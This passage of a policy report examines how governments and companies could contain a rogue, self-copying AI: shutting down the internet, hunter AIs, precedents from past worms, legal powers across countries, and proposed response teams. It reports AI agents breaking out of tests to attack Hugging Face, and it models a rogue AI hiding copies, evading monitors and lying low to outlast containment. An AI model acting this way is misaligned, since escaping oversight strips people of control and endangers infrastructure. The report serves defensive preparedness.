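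Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder to get around, but it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks around the world, and companies operated or planned more than 600 undersea cables in early 2025. Large companies also have private links, and satellites would still carry some traffic. Vermeer thinks cutting off the whole internet in time is physically impossible, though disconnecting the busiest points could slow much of its traffic.

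The harm to people would begin immediately, because payments, emergency services, traffic control and many industrial plants rely on the internet. Responders would have to hunt for the AI's surviving copies without email or online maps, unless they had set up separate communications beforehand.

Slowing the internet may be more useful than Vermeer's doubts suggest, because copying a large model takes far more data than sending it instructions. The larger model in Palisade Research's replication tests can be copied over a one-gigabit connection in about 16 minutes, but would take about 26 hours over one a hundredth as fast. Gruetzemacher also argues that a partial shutdown can be worthwhile, though he expects some spread to continue. Existing copies could still coordinate, since short messages need almost no capacity. Slowing the internet would therefore delay an AI that was still spreading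 but do much less against one that had already spread.

### Using AI to fight AI

The third option is to release AI tools that spread through the same computers as the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and crowd out the rogue AI by using up the computing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. Neither is publicly known to exist.

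Both would need to break into computers, though the rogue AI would presumably have already shown that this was possible. The vermin would also have to keep changing so that the AI couldn't wipe them out. Vermeer prefers to include a kill switch but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it. Without the switch, people could be left with a self-modifying program that fills the world's computers, which would be hard to call tool AI.

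A hunter/killer AI would have one big advantage over the rogue AI, because it could have entire data centres to itself while the rogue ran on whatever machines it could steal. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control. Without that advantage, giving the hunter enough freedom to win might make it impossible to control.

A much simpler precedent is Welchia, a worm that began spreading between Windows computers in August 2003. It deleted an earlier worm, Blaster, and installed the update that protected against it. Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself the following year. But it searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps. Although Welchia could not think or change its goals, it was disruptive enough that security companies treated it as an attack.

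Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, starting with tool AI, then restricting the internet, with the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. The layers could interfere with one another. A hunter/killer AI needs the network to reach infected machines, so shutting the network down too soon would protect the surviving copies of the rogue AI. A pulse could destroy the data centres that the hunter/killer AI runs on.

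### How far Vermeer's conclusion reaches

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. This conclusion is well supported for an electromagnetic pulse, because the plan would have to meet four uncertain conditions he identifies: enough damage, enough weapons, more harm to the AI than to people, and no nuclear retaliation. If each condition had an even chance of being met, and they were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%.

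But Vermeer's conclusion follows partly from the emergency he chose. He excluded smaller measures, such as splitting up networks and cutting power to individual data centres, and any plan that needed long talks with other countries. He also set aside missile strikes and high-powered microwaves after a brief look, because he thought they would be hard to use worldwide. This left one country acting alone, late and without preparation, which few people would expect to go well. Vermeer says that planning beforehand could allow many countries to take quick local action instead.

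The most capable models need large numbers of expensive chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners can turn them off. Many local shutdowns might therefore succeed where one global shutdown would fail. If 50 governments each closed the data centres running the AI on their own territory, none would have to attack another's infrastructure. This approach would be vulnerable to any government that refused or didn't know where its chips were. An AI that could run well on household computers would escape both local shutdowns and chip licences.

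Vermeer also left out attempts to deter, pressure or persuade a rogue AI. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* considers an AI that has fled its developer because it doesn't yet know how to build a successor that would share its goals. It would be only about as capable as people and would have a lot to lose, so a credible threat to shut it down might give people some leverage. They could offer to leave the AI running under restrictions if it revealed its hidden copies. But they would have trouble checking that it had revealed all of them, and an AI that expected them to break the deal would have no reason to accept. Bargaining would make even less sense with a system that no longer needed anything from people.

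Vermeer's finding is therefore best read as a warning against waiting. It provides little evidence against responding early, when the AI is on a few machines whose owners are willing to help.

### Copies that survive

Even a successful shutdown might only postpone the fight. If responders delete 999 of a rogue AI's 1,000 copies, the last one needs about ten doublings to restore the original number. That takes ten days if copies double daily, and two and a half if they double every six hours. As Gruetzemacher puts it, lifting containment without neutralising the AI "essentially resets the clock", although people would know more about their opponent the second time.

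All three versions of the internet shutdown have this weakness, because they would separate the copies without deleting any. Cutting power stops a copy from running but leaves its files on the disk. A hunter/killer AI is the only one of Vermeer's options meant to remove the rogue AI machine by machine. Gruetzemacher thinks it would be more useful for neutralising the rogue AI than for the first emergency response, because it can't immediately cut off the computers, networks and power the rogue AI needs. Once the rogue AI was contained, responders would also have more time to test the hunter.

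The surest method is to keep the containment in place permanently or replace the infected equipment. People might restore electricity but leave the old networks disconnected while they built new ones. Gruetzemacher doubts that any society would accept this unless the disaster had already nearly destroyed it. A rogue AI would have good reason to stay quiet while the internet was off, and the longer it did, the more tempted the people in charge would be to reconnect the internet.

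### Resilience

The harm done by a shutdown also affects whether leaders order it in the first place. Resilience, the ability of society to keep running through an attack or through the countermeasures, can change that calculation. Suppose p is the chance that the threat is as bad as responders fear, s the chance that the shutdown would stop it, H the harm it would prevent and C the harm it would cause. Ordering the shutdown makes sense when:

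p × s × H > C

If a blackout would kill 1 million people but was certain to stop a rogue AI from killing 10 million, leaders should order it once they think the threat is more than 10% likely to be real. If the blackout had only a one-in-five chance of working, they would need to be more than 50% sure. But if food stocks and backup power cut the deaths from the blackout to 100,000, that threshold would fall from 50% to 5%. Leaders could then act on weaker evidence, and so probably earlier, while there are fewer copies of the AI to remove.

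A lower threshold also means more false alarms. At 5%, most shutdowns could be unnecessary, and each would still kill people. A government that kept blacking out its cities over false alarms would not stay in office long. Measures that do little damage and are easy to reverse avoid much of this problem, so it makes sense to find less disruptive ways to close a data centre before planning for a national blackout.

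Gruetzemacher describes a second kind of resilience, which would stop a rogue AI from becoming impossible to remove. For example, robots could have hardware that requires regular authorisation from equipment people control. Power stations could have physical shutdown switches that no hacker could bypass, and restarting the stations might require two people to be present. These measures rely on physical limits that apply even to a superintelligence. They could also deter a rogue AI, because it would have more reason to believe people would go through with a shutdown if it expected them to survive one.

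He considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development, because it doesn't require anyone to give up a profitable technology. It would still be expensive, and most of the work would fall to people outside the AI field, such as grid operators and food and medicine supply planners. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a worldwide loss of infrastructure, but according to Gruetzemacher no country has acted on their findings. Every hospital or water company that comes to depend on AI makes a shutdown more disruptive, so a government that does nothing will find it harder each year to decide to shut AI down.

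## Organisations and legal powers that exist now

Every countermeasure needs someone to carry it out and usually a law that allows them to. Defenders can learn something from the people who have been fighting programs that copy themselves between computers since the 1980s. None of those programs could think, but the people who stopped them still had to work out what was happening, contact one another and persuade strangers to act.

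### The Morris worm and the first response team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread through flaws in Unix, an operating system that many internet computers used. It disabled perhaps 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then online, though both numbers were guesses.

Morris seems to have wanted the worm to spread quietly. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself anyway, so that administrators couldn't keep it out with a fake reply. Copies piled up until the machines became unusable, which is how people noticed. A more carefully designed worm might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

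Nobody was in charge of the response to the Morris worm. Researchers at several universities analysed its code, and a group at Berkeley had worked out how to slow it within about 12 hours. But many sites had disconnected from the network for safety, so the instructions could not reach them. A friend of Morris posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the message took more than a day to get through the clogged network.

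Within weeks DARPA, the American military's research agency, set up the first computer emergency response team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT took calls at any hour, put victims in touch with experts and published fixes. It had no power to give orders. It was useful because people knew whom to call and its staff remembered earlier emergencies. Separate teams had trouble working together during another worm attack in 1989, so they formed an international association, FIRST, which now has hundreds of members.

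### Conficker and a coalition of volunteers

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of those addresses to control the machines. But researchers who had analysed the worm's code could calculate the same lists, so they began registering the addresses first.

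Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to fight the Conficker worm. The group went public in February 2009. In March the worm's author released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread across more than 100 registries, many of them national. The group had a few weeks to persuade the registries to block the addresses, and most registries did.

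In its own review, the group said its main success was keeping the author from controlling the infected machines, and its main failure was not cleaning them. Millions of machines still carried Conficker more than a year later. The group also didn't cut the author off completely, because the new version could pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. In April 2009 the author used this to install spam software and fake antivirus programs.

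A coalition can reach further than an expert or a national agency because its members control the systems that need to be blocked or shut down. Members of this coalition also gave up little, since blocking a meaningless address costs almost nothing. Cloud companies would find it much harder to agree to close profitable data centres. The volunteers were also lucky that the worm's author never used it for anything very destructive.

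### The researcher who halted WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began locking the files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS).

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher on leave from his job, noticed that the WannaCry worm tried to contact an address nobody owned. He registered it for about $11 so he could count infections, as he usually did with such addresses. The worm was programmed to stop if that address answered, so Hutchins halted most of the outbreak without knowing he would.

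Hutchins was skilled enough to look in the right place, but the attackers had built the off switch themselves. Versions of the worm without a working switch appeared within days. Other hackers tried to knock the switch's web address offline, which would have let the original worm start spreading again, so Hutchins and his colleagues had to defend it. A misaligned AI trying to survive would have no reason to include such a switch.

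The official response was slower. The National Audit Office, which checks British government spending, found that the NHS had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack and that it was not immediately clear who should lead.

Hutchins's case shows that an individual can find the answer before any institution does, but governments can't count on someone like him turning up. An official team that vetted its experts might well have rejected him, since the FBI arrested him three months later over malware he had written years earlier.

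### What the American government can order

No federal law expressly lets an official order a company to shut down a rogue AI. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department got two of the most capable models switched off by sending a letter.

The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, not about a model acting on its own.

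The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law that covers emerging technologies essential to national security (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*). This was the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The head of the export control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

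A single department can therefore act within hours, which is encouraging. But the order restricted only who could use the models, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept running them inside the company. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from inside a company. An export order would also do nothing about a stolen copy. And the letter gave no details of the security concern, but engineers trying to stop a rogue AI would need to know what to look for.

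Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, thought the episode showed the lack of a consistent framework. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement a long-term default.

American law allows the FBI to remove hostile software from other people's computers. Since 2016, a single warrant has been able to cover hacked machines in five or more judicial districts. In 2021 the FBI used this power to delete back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of email servers, without first asking the owners. In a later operation it deleted a Chinese spying program called PlugX from about 4,250 computers, which took nine warrants and several months. These warrants are the closest thing yet to a legal basis for a hunter/killer AI, at least in the United States. However, the FBI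 already knew exactly what PlugX looked like and how to make it delete itself, and it would be less likely to know these things about a rogue AI.

A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 created a programme that lets approved companies spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers abroad. The Justice and Homeland Security departments must approve each operation in writing, and companies still can't hack back on their own initiative, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment Of Program For Private-Sector Participation In Cyber Operations*. The rules define a target as a foreign group that is not part of a government. A rogue AI with no people behind it would not obviously qualify, but Congress or the president could extend the definition.

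The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president a much blunter power. After proclaiming a war or the threat of one, the president can close facilities for wire communication. Lawyers disagree about how much of the internet this power covers.

### The White House accord and the task force

In place of new laws, the Trump administration has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control they agreed to:

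- monitoring of models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking or gaining access they should not have
- an internal team that checks the monitoring and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest

The monitoring would address one of OpenAI's main failures before the Hugging Face attack. But no layer requires a company to be able to stop a model quickly, or lets an official order the company to stop one. President Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

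On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will monitor its models for unexpected access to other systems. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month to examine a company before that review.

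The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is responsible for the administration's side of the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. It has committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, runs the reporting and response committee. His job includes developing ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

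That committee is the closest Washington has to a defender against rogue AI, but it was still designing its alarm system in October, three months after the Hugging Face attack. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. As of early October, nothing published gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Clayton has said that the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission would deal with wrongdoing. Both can punish a company afterwards, but neither is set up to stop an AI during an attack.

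The White House set up the task force for 120 days from 15 October. Unless Trump extends it, it will expire around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' January deadline.

MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, told CNBC the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to say they had done their work. At present, it often has to. A June executive order created a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but it is voluntary. The framework was still secret in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it, so outsiders could not tell whether it included any plan for a model that escaped human control.

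### State reporting laws and bills in Congress

American states have gone further on reporting. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A New York law due to take effect in January 2027 sets a 72-hour limit. Illinois requires safety audits.

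California's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Much of what OpenAI's agents did would probably fall outside these terms. The report on a qualifying incident is due within 15 days, long enough for an AI whose copies doubled daily to go from one copy to about 33,000. The emergency office can pass on a warning, but the law does not let it order a shutdown.

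Several bills in Congress would give federal officials clearer powers:

| Bill | Deadline for reports | Who could act, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | The Commerce Department would alert congressional leaders to the worst incidents within 48 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident |
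| Frontier Act | Not yet settled | The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" |

The Kill Switch Act has the most detailed procedure. The homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before giving an order. Grounds for an order include an AI sabotaging a shutdown command, hiding its actions from monitors or getting unauthorised access to its own weights, Anadolu Agency reports. The secretary could also act if an AI's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. The company would have to obey the order while it appealed.

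Several of those triggers can occur before any harm, which makes the bill more useful to a defender than California's law. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest companies the bill covers earn about $1.4 million a day from the AI in question, so the fine would ruin them, but the largest could afford it for a while.

The Frontier Act would let the government suspend a model's development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It might therefore apply to an unreleased model that the Kill Switch Act would not cover. The Frontier Act's sponsors have been arguing over how far it should override state law.

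Ted Lieu, who wrote the Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, wants Congress to pass it this year. He will join the Democratic leadership in January, when his party takes control of the House, so the bill is more likely to pass than it was in July. But Trump opposes most regulation of the AI industry, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will struggle.

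### Britain

Britain has more expertise in AI than authority over it. AISI tests some advanced models before release, but GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* points out that testing tends to lag behind and that some risks appear only once companies and agencies are using a model.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined how prepared Britain was for AI security incidents. It concluded that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in a crisis and relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

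Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make temporary regulations in an emergency, or when one is about to happen. These regulations can let officials seize or destroy property. Parliament has to approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. A separate law lets ministers order the communications regulator to suspend a network to protect the public.

In principle, a minister could have a British data centre closed overnight, but would first have to be satisfied that existing law was inadequate or too slow. No government has used the Act for anything like this, and ministers did not use its emergency powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The think tank's complaint is therefore strongest for the early stage of an incident, when shutting down a few machines would do the most good but officials would struggle to show that the country faced an emergency.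 No British power would apply to a model running in another country, for example in a data centre in Virginia.

### The European Union

Among these governments, the European Commission has the clearest legal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission. A code of practice that many of them signed sets the reporting deadline at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights elsewhere.

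These are regulatory powers, and regulators usually ask for documents before they give orders. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, about five months after the attack on Hugging Face. Investigations could make both companies more careful, but they are a poor guide to how the Commission would act in an emergency.

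The AI Act may not cover the cases that prompted the investigations. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' internal tests. The Commission could answer that the agents had left the test and broken into real companies' systems. If the lawyers are right, the EU can keep a dangerous model off its market but can't make the developer stop running it.

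### China

In February 2025 China's government published a revised National Emergency Response Plan that names AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. The plan sorts emergencies into four levels of severity, with local governments handling the lesser ones and the national government taking over the worst. China therefore has a general emergency system that includes AI, which the players in the American and European exercises lacked. However, a mention in a general plan is much less than instructions for isolating a data centre.

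China's other powers probably matter more. Since November 2025, operators of critical networks have had as little as an hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, while California allows 15 days to report an AI incident. China's national government can also cut off communications in part of the country. After riots in 2009, it kept most of Xinjiang off the wider internet for about ten months.

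A government willing to do that could act against a rogue AI faster than a democracy. But it may be worse at finding out that something is wrong, because local officials and companies that fear punishment have a reason to hide accidents. Bengio also argues that authoritarian governments lack people to correct their mistakes. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and an emergency order cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

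### Who could do what

| Government | Who would hear of an incident | Who could order a stop | What the order would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | State offices; federal agencies mostly through voluntary reports | The Commerce Department, indirectly; the president in war | Models used only inside a company; copies abroad |
| United Kingdom | AISI and the NCSC, mostly through voluntary reports | Ministers, through temporary regulations | Models that run abroad |
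| European Union | The Commission | The Commission, for models on the European market | Possibly, tests of unreleased models |
| China | Internet regulators and local governments | Local governments and the national government | Downloaded copies abroad |

In all four places, the developer or cloud company would still have to carry out most orders, because officials do not directly control its machines. The company can also act first, without anyone's permission.

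### Arrangements between governments

A rogue AI could spread to another country as quickly as a file can be copied. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had asked for almost the same measures.

A channel between governments is useful only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A rogue AI might attack during a similar dispute, and both sides would then have to decide whether to believe what they heard. Regular test calls between the two sides' technical staff would help, because the staff would at least know one another.

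Under the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) promised to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert would therefore not reach the governments of the two countries with the most computing power unless a company passed it on.

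Neither arrangement settles when a government should pick up the phone. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose eight tests, applied in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? Military uses, for example, are not.
3. Does it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once.
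4. Is it part of a pattern that officials should judge as a whole?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. Would containing it take cooperation across borders?
7. Would any irreversible harm reach beyond the country where it began?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

The third test is the most valuable to a defender because it doesn't require proof of harm. A developer that loses its model's weights often can't see what happens to them, so a rule that requires confirmed harm may lead to a report only when it is too late. Gomez and Machado found this flaw in both the European and Californian rules. Under their test, OpenAI's discovery in May that agents had been getting onto the internet without permission might have been enough to alert other governments, six weeks before the attack.

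It might also have produced many alerts. A foreign ministry told about each of the 44 cases of misbehaving agents that METR had documented would soon stop paying attention. The second test's exclusion of military systems is a more serious flaw, because armies are among the more likely sources of a rogue AI and their governments would be the least willing to admit to an accident.

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, recommends preparing options for governments in advance, because improvising everything during an AI crisis would take too long. Governments would still decide during the crisis whether to use them. Chatham House also wants existing channels to connect technical experts with policymakers.

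### Proposals for a dedicated body

RAND's 2025 report on preparing for loss of control found gaps at every stage of a response. Governments and companies did not agree on the warning signs, and there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment might fail if an AI gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed. RAND proposed that existing organisations do the work of preparing. Developers would write escalation procedures and hold exercises, AI security institutes would help with coordination and research, and governments would consider requiring companies to report incidents.

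Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also does not propose a new organisation. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, drew 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works, then sorted loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" does too little damage to count as a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

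Defenders would mainly work on the bounded cases, so whether they need their own organisation depends on how often those cases are likely to happen. Apollo Research expects such cases sooner or later if very capable systems get wide access to important infrastructure, because no complex technology has ever run without unexpected failures. It therefore first recommends limiting what each AI system can access. It also calls for emergency response plans that are easy to carry out, but doesn't say who should write them.

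Rick Smith makes the most direct call for a dedicated defender in his essay *The AI Kill Switch is Dead*. He proposes a "Super-Intelligence Response Team", a small unit within DARPA or a new agency, and compares it to the Navy SEALs. He argues that policing tamed human violence by making sure that violent people were always outnumbered, and that AI needs the same treatment. The essay is advocacy, and Smith has spent his career selling equipment to the police as the founder of Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras.

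In an emergency, government experts and engineers from competing AI companies would work as a team under a joint command. They would have "hunter AIs" to find and remove rogue agents, a hotline to a matching team in Beijing, and regular drills with the heads of the companies. Smith thinks the team might have only minutes to days to respond.

He wrote after OpenClaw, a program that lets people run an AI agent on their own computers, spread rapidly among developers. He concedes that some of the alarming stories about it may be untrue. He worries about what will happen when such agents no longer depend on a company's model. He writes that "there is no CEO to call" if 100,000 copies of a rogue superintelligence are running in people's homes.

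That describes the problem well, but it undermines part of his solution. Having the heads of AI companies on call helps most when the companies control the machines, but in the case that worries him, nearly everything would depend on the hunter AIs. Smith also doesn't say what law would let the team enter 100,000 private computers. One reader replied that a human-led team might always be too slow against copies that multiply exponentially, and another feared that a hunter AI might shut down vital infrastructure because of a false alarm.

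The hotline and the drills are the best parts of the proposal, and neither needs a new agency. The joint command has a partial precedent in the Conficker Working Group, where competitors cooperated because the worm threatened all of them. Competitors might cooperate again, though a company whose own model had escaped might be reluctant because it would want to protect its secrets and avoid lawsuits.

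### The case for using existing agencies

The strongest argument for extending existing agencies is that nobody will know at the start that the attacker is a rogue AI. A water company whose pumps fail will call its usual security contractor or the national cyber agency. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after shutting them out. A specialised team that waited for confirmation that an AI was acting alone would arrive late.

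Existing agencies also get regular practice. The NCSC's staff deal with attacks every week, while a team reserved for rogue AI might spend years on drills and lose its best people to companies that pay more. Established agencies also already answer to courts and legislators, which reduces the danger that a defender becomes too powerful.

The United States could build on a 2016 presidential directive that put the FBI in charge of pursuing whoever is behind a major cyberattack, the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping the victims, and the director of national intelligence in charge of gathering intelligence. This arrangement would fit a rogue AI awkwardly, since the FBI would have no one to arrest. But the FBI could still use its warrants to remove copies of the AI, and adding an AI developer to its contacts would be easier than building a new agency.

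Existing agencies have weaknesses that a new mandate won't fix. America's civilian cyber agency, CISA, which would carry out orders under the Kill Switch Act, lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Few cyber agencies employ people who can quickly study an unfamiliar AI model. Ordinary crime also keeps agencies so busy that they can easily put off preparing for an unprecedented event.

A small specialist unit within an existing agency would deal with much of this. Britain is closest to having one, because AISI has people who know how advanced models behave and the NCSC has people who remove intruders. The two groups would need a joint on-call rota, their own computers and models, and a legal way to get a data centre closed. If AI systems became capable of spreading widely on their own, the unit could grow into something like Smith's team or Bengio's laboratories, whereas starting from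 nothing at that point would take too long.

### Tasks that no one clearly owns

No organisation has the job of comparing signs of an AI attack from different places. In July 2026 Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence, and they combined it only by talking to each other. If an AI attacked 50 organisations in ten countries, their reports would go to police forces, cyber agencies, regulators and a Californian emergency office. These bodies have no routine for recognising that the same system was behind all the attacks.

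Nobody in the United States, and perhaps nobody in Europe, has a clear power to make a developer stop running an unreleased model. Unreleased models include the newest and most capable ones, which are the most likely to cause trouble.

No one is responsible for finding and deleting every copy of a misaligned AI on machines whose owners are unknown, careless or abroad. With a warrant, the FBI can delete copies on machines in the United States.

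Someone would also have to declare the emergency over. Developers decide for themselves when to restart a model, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests too early in July 2026. A developer or government can reconnect the machines a rogue AI was using without an outside body agreeing that the AI is gone.

Finally, no one has promised to pay for mistakes. A cloud company that shuts down a data centre on an official's advice could face claims from every customer who lost money, and it might have no defence if the alarm turned out to be false. Its lawyers would want to settle the question of liability before the company cut the power, and in an emergency the AI would still be spreading while they discussed it.
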